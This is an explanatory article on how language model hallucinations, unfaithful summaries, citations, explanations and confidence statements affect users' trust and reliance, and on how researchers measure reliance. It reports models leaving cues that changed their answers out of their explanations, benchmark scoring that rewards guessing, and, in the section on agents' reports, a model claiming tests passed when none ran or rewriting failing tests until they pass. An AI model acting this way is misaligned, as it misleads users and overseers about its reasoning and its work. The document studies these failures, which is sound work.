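# How factual errors and unfaithful outputs from language models affect users' trust and reliance

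## What do trust, reliance and error mean when people work with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that answers or continues the text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarize documents, write code and draft reports. Some of what the models produce is false, and the false parts are usually as well written as the true ones. Researchers who study the effects of these errors look at how often users accept false answers and how often they reject correct ones.

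In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government-commissioned review, priced at about AU$440,000, because the review contained made-up academic citations and an invented quotation. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the damage to text that read as authoritative when it was not. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with figures. An analyst might ask a model for a paragraph on the rental market and get a good one that gives the vacancy rate as 3.1% when it is actually 1.3%. The analyst would notice a clumsy sentence at once, but could not find this error by reading the paragraph carefully, because finding it requires checking the figure against the actual rate.

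### Factuality and hallucination

Factuality is whether what an output says about the world is true. One number in the analyst's paragraph is false, and the rest may be correct.

"Hallucination" is a looser term. Many researchers use it for plausible falsehoods. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also includes outputs that contradict the text a model was given, such as a summary stating that a regulator rejected a vaccine when, according to the article, it approved one. Such an output is unfaithful even if the source is wrong. The term therefore covers plausible outputs that are either false or unsupported, and a published "hallucination rate" means little unless readers know which kind the researchers counted. The theory and most of the rates that follow concern false statements about the world.

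### Why fluent text can be false

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give more useful answers. The model learns grammar, spelling and tone well in pretraining because they recur in millions of sentences, but a little-known person's birthday may appear in the text once or not at all.

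In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn.

They also proved that pretraining leads to such errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Divide all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Make up a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Then use the model itself as the judge: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this judge gets wrong sets a floor under the share of errors that the model will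 write:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the weighting. Each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but an error that passes has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's own output, which is more than twice that weight. Valid statements that the judge rejects also raise the floor, because the probability they lack mostly goes to errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that threshold, and pretraining pushes it toward zero.

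The misclassification rate remains, and it has to be high for facts that follow no pattern. The model's minimum error rate on such facts is roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

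Some theorists call hallucination inevitable. Cossio presents a proof that every computable model's output must differ from the correct output on some inputs. The proof allows only one correct output per question, so it would also count "I don't know" as an error. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion. A program that answered only from a fixed table and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never make a false statement, though it would be of little use. They think the more important question is why models still decline to answer so rarely after post-training.

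Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

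In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer when the two versions disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, which a leaderboard would use to rank them. The researchers propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, for instance, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The experiment shows that accuracy scoring penalizes a model for withholding answers even when this reduces its errors, but not how much of the present error rate comes from that scoring.

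Human judgment adds a second pressure. In a common form of post-training, raters compare answers and developers train the model toward the ones the raters prefer. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They also favour answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

Polished prose can be a weak sign that a human author was careful, because someone who took care with the writing may also have taken care with the facts. A model writes false sentences as easily as true ones, so polish is a much less useful sign in its output, but readers still rely on it. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess answers from several models over three rounds. The assessors often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and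 as the tasks became denser, they relied more on form and accepted well-written wrong answers.

### How often leading models are wrong

Measured error rates for language models in late 2026 range from around one in a hundred to more than one in ten, largely because testers asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

The most current figures on factual recall come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79% of the questions correctly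 and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model is therefore wrong on about 12% of questions and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

The same page lists a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, whereas Voss reports it as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. The 4% rate therefore means that Carbon nearly always declines or gives a partial answer when it lacks the correct one. If it gets at least 45% of the questions right, as Voss's account implies, it answers little more than 2% of all questions wrongly. By Artificial Analysis's definition, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of more than 50%, although it is wrong on only about one question in eight. A user who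 wants the most correct answers and a user who wants the fewest false ones could reasonably choose different models.

Developers change how they balance this trade-off from one release to the next. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

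Web search lowers the hallucination rate, but how much depends on the task. HalluHard is a benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of HalluHard cases without search and about 30% with it. On prompts that ask for long factual answers, OpenAI measured a rate of about 1% for its GPT-5 Thinking model with browsing on. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap between 30% and 1% is too wide to be explained by differences between the models alone. HalluHard's questions require details that few texts mention, and a model that finds the right page can still misreport it.

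Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A long answer contains many claims that could be wrong, and the per-response rate is the relevant one for someone who pastes whole answers into a report.

Chatbots also make less dramatic errors when they answer everyday questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports accurate answers to many of the questions, but also answers that presented outdated figures as current or applied the rules for one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. These errors are harder to catch than inventions because the statements were once true or are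 true in part of the country.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Psychologists studied how people respond to fallible machines long before language models existed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that work on language models still builds on, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, which for a language model means using its output in an answer, a decision or a piece of work.

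Lee and See treat trust as an attitude toward a system. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust as the intention itself, a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See object that this definition mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and lack of time, which also change what people do.

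Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An analyst with ten minutes to a deadline may rely on a vacancy rate from the model despite doubting it, because there is no time to look it up. A colleague may trust the model to write a good two-line email but still type it herself, because describing the email would take longer than writing it.

Studies of language models do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees used model outputs without checking them. They describe these employees in one place as relying on the outputs and in another as trusting them. The survey figure supports only the first description, because some of the employees may have skipped checking because they were short of time, not because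 they trusted the outputs.

Vulnerability is the other part of the definition that is often left out. One of the 192 people whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". This is hardly trust in Lee and See's sense, since the respondent has nothing to lose. The informative figure is the 70 to 80% that the same person gave for cases where the answer has to be correct.

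### When reliance is appropriate

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, so that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also recall paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. For single outputs of a language model, the possibilities are these:

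| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the model is at the task. It concerns the model's general reliability, while appropriate reliance concerns each individual output. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the user believes exactly that. The user's trust is calibrated, but if they accept all 100 answers, they still over-rely on the model in ten cases. Rejecting ten answers at random to match the 90% makes things worse, because the user rejects, on average, nine right answers and only one wrong one. To rely on the model more appropriately, the user needs some way to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

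Following a wrong answer from a usually reliable model can be reasonable. If the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the user alone would get 60, and the user can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, the best available policy is to accept them all. "Overreliance" describes the outcome and does not by itself mean the user was at fault. It is reasonable to blame a user who ignored a warning sign, such as a figure that contradicts a table on the previous page, or skipped a check that was worth making. If one figure in ten is wrong and each wrong figure takes five hours to repair, a check that reliably finds the error saves half an hour on average, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that. For a figure in a private note, where an error does little harm, even a one-minute check may not be worth making.

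Users also need different levels of trust for different tasks, because a language model's error rate varies so much between them. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that is set separately for each function of a system. A user with high functional specificity would let a model fix grammar unsupervised but look up every statistic it supplied, while a user without it may trust the statistics because the model did well on grammar.

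### What makes the work collaborative

Lee and See treat reliance as switching automation on or off, and acknowledge that this simplifies a more graded process. The simplification leaves out most of what people do with a language model. A task is collaborative when the user can accept, edit, question or check each output before it goes into the result, and the result contains work from both the user and the model. For example, one of Ryser and colleagues' respondents asks the model to shorten or rearrange sentences they have written, then keeps all, some or none of the result.

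Reliance therefore varies within a single paragraph. The analyst may rewrite the opening, cut a sentence, ask the model to explain the trend and leave the vacancy rate as it stands. The analyst has then relied completely on the model for the one false claim, yet would count as a critical user if judged by the number of words changed. The paragraph goes out in the analyst's style and under the analyst's name, so the next reader has even less reason to doubt the vacancy rate.

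## In what ways can an output be unfaithful, and which can a user see?

The false vacancy rate in the analyst's paragraph was an error about the world. If the analyst had asked the model to summarize a housing report, the figure could also have misstated the report, and either error can occur without the other. Source faithfulness means that an output states only what the text given to the model supports. Suppose the true vacancy rate is 1.3%, and the report either gives it correctly or misprints it as 3.1%.

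| | The summary's figure is true | The summary's figure is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It matches the report** | The report gives 1.3% and the summary repeats it | The report misprints 3.1% and the summary repeats it |
| **It departs from the report** | The report misprints 3.1% and the summary silently gives 1.3% | The report gives 1.3% and the summary gives 3.1% |

The silent correction helps a reader who only wants to know the vacancy rate, but it hides the misprint from anyone who is reviewing the report or plans to quote it. A summary can help both kinds of reader by giving 3.1% as the report's figure and noting that other evidence points to 1.3%.

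### Checking a summary against its source

An unfaithful summary either misrepresents its source, often by contradicting it, or adds something the source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, respectively. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, which names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary described Khan as a former mayor, which misrepresents the article. Another dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article.

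To measure source faithfulness, researchers break a summary into separate claims and mark each one as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it. To measure factuality, they also have to compare the claims with outside evidence.

A summary of an accurate source might make 20 claims. If the source supports 17 of them, contradicts 2 and does not mention the last, which is true, then support is 85% and factual accuracy is 90%, because the unmentioned claim also counts as correct. If the source were wrong on one of the 17 points, support would stay at 85% and accuracy would fall to 85%. Neither percentage measures omissions, so a summary could score 100% on both and still leave out the source's most important finding.

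Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the unsupported words in summaries of 500 BBC articles, then had annotators check the marked summaries against Wikipedia and Google. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from each of four systems contained something unsupported, and more than 90% of the additions were false. These systems are older than ChatGPT, and their rates don't apply to current models. The study also found something unsupported in 77% of the journalists' own one-sentence summaries, and this result is less dated. A BBC article's opening sentence often includes facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. A rate of unfaithful summaries can therefore include many harmless additions, unless the researchers report those separately.

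A user who has the source can make the same comparison by hand. Contradictions are usually easier to confirm than additions, because a single passage can prove a contradiction, while confirming an addition requires searching the whole document. A user who asked for the summary to avoid reading the source will do neither, and can't judge its faithfulness by how closely it resembles a good summary. ROUGE, a standard score based on the words a summary shares with a human-written one, had a correlation of no more than 0.2 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. A program trained to detect whether one text follows from another reached 0.43.

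### Citation support

Citation support is whether a cited source backs the claim it is cited for. It can fail because the source does not exist, as in the Deloitte review, or because a real source does not contain the claim. The claim may still be true. For example, a model could give the correct vacancy rate but cite a housing report that does not mention vacancies.

Researchers check citations much as they check summaries, except that the model has chosen the source. For each cited claim, they open the source and look for a passage that supports the claim. They can then report the percentage of citations that support their claims and the percentage of all claims that a cited source supports. If an answer makes ten claims, cites a source for eight of them, and six of those sources support their claims, the two figures are 75% and 60%.

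A user can see that a citation is there, and a dead link is an obvious warning. But a working link to a real report looks the same whether or not the report supports the claim, so the user has to open the report and find the relevant passage to check.

### Whether an explanation gives the real reasons

An explanation is faithful if the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A program that learns from human-written explanations can produce very plausible ones that have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, and believes the prediction is based on those reasons.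 If it isn't, a convincing explanation does more harm than an obviously bad one.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model had reached its answer would not need one. Researchers therefore have to change something that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for language models in 2023, by planting cues in questions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a version with these steps:

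1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash, and the model correctly picks the Mississippian.
2. Ask again, with an added sentence to the effect that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
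4. Have a second model judge whether the explanation acknowledges that the cue changed the answer. Merely repeating the sentence about the professor does not count.

In one explanation, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply stated that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. Someone who read only the second explanation would see, at most, an ordinary mistake about archaeology. The test is imperfect because models also change their answers by chance in about 1 to 5% of cases, but the cues produced switches in roughly 10 to 30%.

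Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, explain themselves more faithfully. With the professor cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence in 59% of the switched cases, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. But the rate was close to zero for every model when the cue was a user's follow-up, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", which is the cue users are most likely to give unintentionally.

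Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of cue and found lower rates for reasoning models: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for cues that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for cues that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The studies show that omission was common and very uneven, but none of the models tested is among the leaders of late 2026, so the studies do not give a rate for the models people use now.

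A user often sees even less than these rates imply, because reasoning models write their working separately from their answers, and many products hide or shorten the working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the working and the answer for keywords related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model gave the cued wrong answer. The keywords appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgment in *Lie to Me*, which counted acknowledgments in the working. In 92.5% of its cases here, the keywords appeared only in the working, so someone who read just the answer would have missed them.

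The 55.4% may be too high, because keyword matching can pick up words such as "source" and "pattern" that appear by accident, especially in working that runs to thousands of words. Some of the models might also have given the same wrong answer without the cue. But the gap between working and answer is large, and only 0.5% of cases had keywords in the answer but not in the working.

Asking the model to disclose what influenced it does not solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted misleading hints in questions for 11 models that were leading in December 2025. Their explanations mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with the ones above, because it includes trials in which the hint had no influence for the model to report. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta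 concludes that they had noticed the hints and left them out of their explanations, but this was a leading question. When instructed to look for hints and report them, the models reported one every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test treats every omission as unfaithfulness. Explaining in words a computation spread across a huge network requires leaving things out, and the reasons an explanation does include may still have mattered. To check this, they replaced each explanation that had failed the cue test with three dots and had the model answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Where the answer changed, the explanation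 had helped to produce it even though it did not mention the cue.

The researchers also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from a small Google model mentioned the cue was close to 90%. Generating more explanations hardly helped when the cue was a tag in the question's formatting or a black square beside an option. The professor result is weaker than it looks, because if each explanation has any chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention rises with every attempt. The result shows that the model can produce a fuller explanation, but a user normally reads only one explanation.

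The objection limits what the cue test can prove. A low rate is good evidence that explanations leave out influences that changed the answer, but much weaker evidence that the reasons they do give are made up. The omission matters to users either way, because someone who does not know that a professor's opinion changed the answer has no reason to ask whether the professor was right.

### Why studies of trust must vary plausibility and faithfulness separately

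Faithful explanations can be less convincing than unfaithful ones. In the temple-mound example, the faithful explanation sounds hesitant and defers to someone else, while the unfaithful one sounds expert. Post-training may widen this difference. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the programs that rate outputs during post-training. When it scored pairs of explanations, it usually gave the higher score to the one that left out the cue.

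If researchers show faithful explanations to one group and unfaithful ones to another, a difference in trust could therefore come from how convincing the explanations sound. A better experiment would use four explanations of the same answer, one for each combination of faithful or unfaithful and convincing or unconvincing. The researchers would need something like the cue test to establish faithfulness, and a separate group of readers to rate how convincing each explanation is.

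In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people news headlines that a model had suggested, some with ordinary explanations and some with explanations that the researchers had told the model to falsify. People ranked the falsified ones as less trustworthy when comparing them side by side with the others, but did not rate them differently when judging each response alone. The study assumed, without measuring it, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning, so the lower ranking might be a response to how the falsified explanations were written.

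Better decisions by users don't show that a system's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system worked.

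### Whether stated certainty matches internal uncertainty

Confidence faithfulness is whether the certainty a model expresses matches its internal uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure the two sides separately. For the wording, they use a second model to estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging by the phrasing alone. For the internal side, they ask the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that do not contradict the original. The score for a response is then

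faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness of wording − internal confidence|

with the average taken over its claims. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1961, and 12 of the 20 repeated answers agree while 8 give another year. Its internal confidence is 0.6. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 0.6. A hedged version that readers would take as 60% likely scores 1. The score also falls if the model hedges a claim that it repeats every time.

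To compare models, the researchers average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a model that hedged every claim to 50% would score 0.75 even though its hedging had no relation to its internal confidence, so it also matters whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

The GPT and Gemini models of early 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found average scores of 0.36 to 0.54. When they asked the models to express uncertainty and kept the best prompt for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was weaker than 0.25. A reader could therefore learn little from the prompted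 hedges about which answers the model would have changed on another try.

Newer work casts doubt on how precisely anyone can measure a model's internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated reasoning models' confidence in their working in three ways: from the probabilities of possible next words, from those probabilities combined with the network's internal activity, and from whether the model writes a consistent step when it restarts from the same point. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its internal confidence was 0.61, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on the estimate. Its wording therefore either roughly matched its internal confidence or was much too cautious by comparison. Only 11% of its final answers were correct. Gani and colleagues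 also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models and found that reasoning training did not by itself improve the match between wording and internal confidence.

The QwQ-32B result suggests that a model can express its certainty faithfully and still be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a faithful "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and a faithful "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. A model that has learned a wrong date thoroughly will repeat it every time, so its confident wording will be faithful.

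They still think hedging is better than withholding every doubtful answer. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to lower that rate to 5%. With faithful hedges, it could give those answers and mark them as doubtful.

A user can see whether an answer is hedged, but not how confident the model is internally. Asking the same question in several new conversations is a rough test of that confidence, because answers that differ suggest the model is unsure. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, though each looked definite by itself. Even if the answers agree, they may still be wrong.

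### A model's report of its own work

Models that can run code, search files or send messages also describe what they have done. A model might write that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, when it ran none. This is a false statement about the world, but a user may not be able to detect it by consulting a reference book or inspecting the finished program. The user would need to check the record of the model's actions.

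A user can check the actions a model reports by looking for each one in a log kept by the software that ran the commands. The model's own account is not enough, because it can contain the same error. If the model reports that all tests passed, a log showing three failures contradicts the report, and a log with no test run leaves it unsupported. Reported actions are easier to check than reported reasons, because running a test leaves a readable record and the causes of an answer usually do not.

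A user who has the log and can read it can tell whether the tests ran. The final message alone is not enough, because a model can write "all tests passed" without having run them. Even a complete log does not show that the tests were any good. A model can rewrite a failing test until it passes and then truthfully report that all the tests passed. To notice this, the user has to check the changes to the tests as well as the result.

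## How are effects on trust and reliance measured?

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the model's answer, and then answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done without the model, so researchers can tell when the advice changed someone's mind. Psychologists developed this design to study how people take advice from one another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, 20 of which used this design.

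Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews, participants judged 16 more without feedback. For each review, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw a program's answer, and could then change their own answer and rating. The program was a simple text classifier, not a language model, but the same measures work for any adviser whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

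In some experiments, participants see the advice together with the question. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the researchers don't know what each participant would have answered alone, so they have to compare the group with another group that got no advice.

### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of users' final answers that match the model's. It is a poor measure of reliance because someone who already knows that Paris is the capital of France can agree with the model without relying on it. The switch fraction excludes such cases by counting only initial disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of those disagreements in which the user changes to the model's answer.

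For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far the user moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

If an analyst guesses a vacancy rate of 2%, the model gives 4% and the analyst settles on 3%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted it completely. But neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction measures whether the advice was right.

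### Adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues therefore sort the disagreements by who was right, and calculate two rates:

- **Adoption of correct advice:** of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the user changed to the model's answer.
- **Resistance to wrong advice:** of the cases in which the user was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

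They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always made the right choice would score 1 on both.

Suppose a user and a model answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The user alone gets 60 right, the model gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 48 questions, only the model on 32, only the user on 12, and neither on 8. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the user's final accuracy, which assumes that people keep an answer when the model agrees with it:

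final accuracy = um + (1 − u)m × adoption + u(1 − m) × resistance

Here u is the user's accuracy alone and m is the model's. An eager user who adopts 28 of the 32 correct suggestions and resists 3 of the 12 wrong ones ends with 48 + 28 + 3 = 79 right answers. Someone who chose perfectly between the two answers would get 92. A more wary user can also reach 79 in a very different way:

| | Eager user | Wary user |
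|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 28 of 32 (0.875) | 20 of 32 (0.625) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 3 of 12 (0.25) | 11 of 12 (0.92) |
| Switch fraction | 37 of 44 (84%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Agreement fraction | 93% | 77% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 79% |

A study that reported only average accuracy would show the same 19-point gain for both users. It would not show that the eager user changed nine right answers to wrong ones, or that the wary user rejected 12 correct suggestions.

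The rate of overreliance also depends on whether researchers count the eight questions that both the user and the model got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, because the model only confirmed a mistake the user had already made. By their count, the wary user over-relied in 1 of 12 cases, or 8%. If overreliance means accepting any wrong answer from the model, the rate is 9 of 20, or 45%. The narrower count is better for measuring how often a model misleads people, and the broader one for measuring how many of its errors they accept. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the narrower count, ten that used the broader one and two that used a third approach, so overreliance rates from different studies are often not comparable.

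### Following too much advice or the wrong advice

The eager user could improve by following less advice, or by choosing better which advice to follow. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two sources of loss by comparing a person's score with three others:

1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the model's. In the example, it is 80.
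2. The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing case by case with the same information. It is at most 92.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who has to switch exactly as often as the real user did.

The reliance loss is how far the constrained benchmark falls below the benchmark, and it comes from following too much or too little advice. The discrimination loss is how far the user's actual score falls below the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 12 points here.

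The eager user switched 37 times. An ideal chooser who had to switch 37 times would take all 32 correct suggestions and 5 wrong ones, and would score 87. This gives the eager user a reliance loss of 5/12 and a discrimination loss of 8/12. The wary user switched 21 times. An ideal chooser who had to switch 21 times would score 81, which gives the wary user a reliance loss of 11/12 and a discrimination loss of 2/12. The eager user mostly needs help telling right answers from wrong ones, while the wary user mostly needs to accept more advice.

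This calculation uses a benchmark of 92, which users can reach only if something in the questions or answers reveals the model's errors. Otherwise, the best they can do is follow the model every time and score 80, only one point more than the eager user. Guo and colleagues handle this problem by estimating an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark.

The method used by Guo and colleagues can change how an experiment is interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had not improved their scores because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the advice more often than was ideal, but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much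 better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the participants' judgment to the AI's. Such an experiment can hardly show that people and AI do better together than the AI does alone.

Berger and colleagues make a similar separation using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Discrimination, written d′, is z(share of correct advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Response bias, measured separately, is how readily someone accepts advice of any quality. Across ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, people who disagreed with the AI resisted wrong advice in 80% of cases but adopted correct advice in only 34%. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, so these people were about as bad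 at recognizing errors as the eager user, who accepts nearly everything and has a d′ of 0.48.

The average rate of appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. Similarly, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two systems can produce equal accuracy scores even though one of them leads people to accept weaker evidence.

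### When checking pays

Outside the laboratory, a user can also check an answer before deciding. As a general rule, checking pays when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

If a check takes 2 minutes and always finds the error, and an undetected error wastes 30 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than 2/30, or about 6.7%, of the outputs are wrong. If the check finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 13.3%. A check is also only worthwhile if its result could change what the user does. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) test whether models, rather than people, choose their checks sensibly. In one of their scenarios, a test carries a penalty of 0.30 but lowers the expected loss by only 0.046, so skipping it is better.

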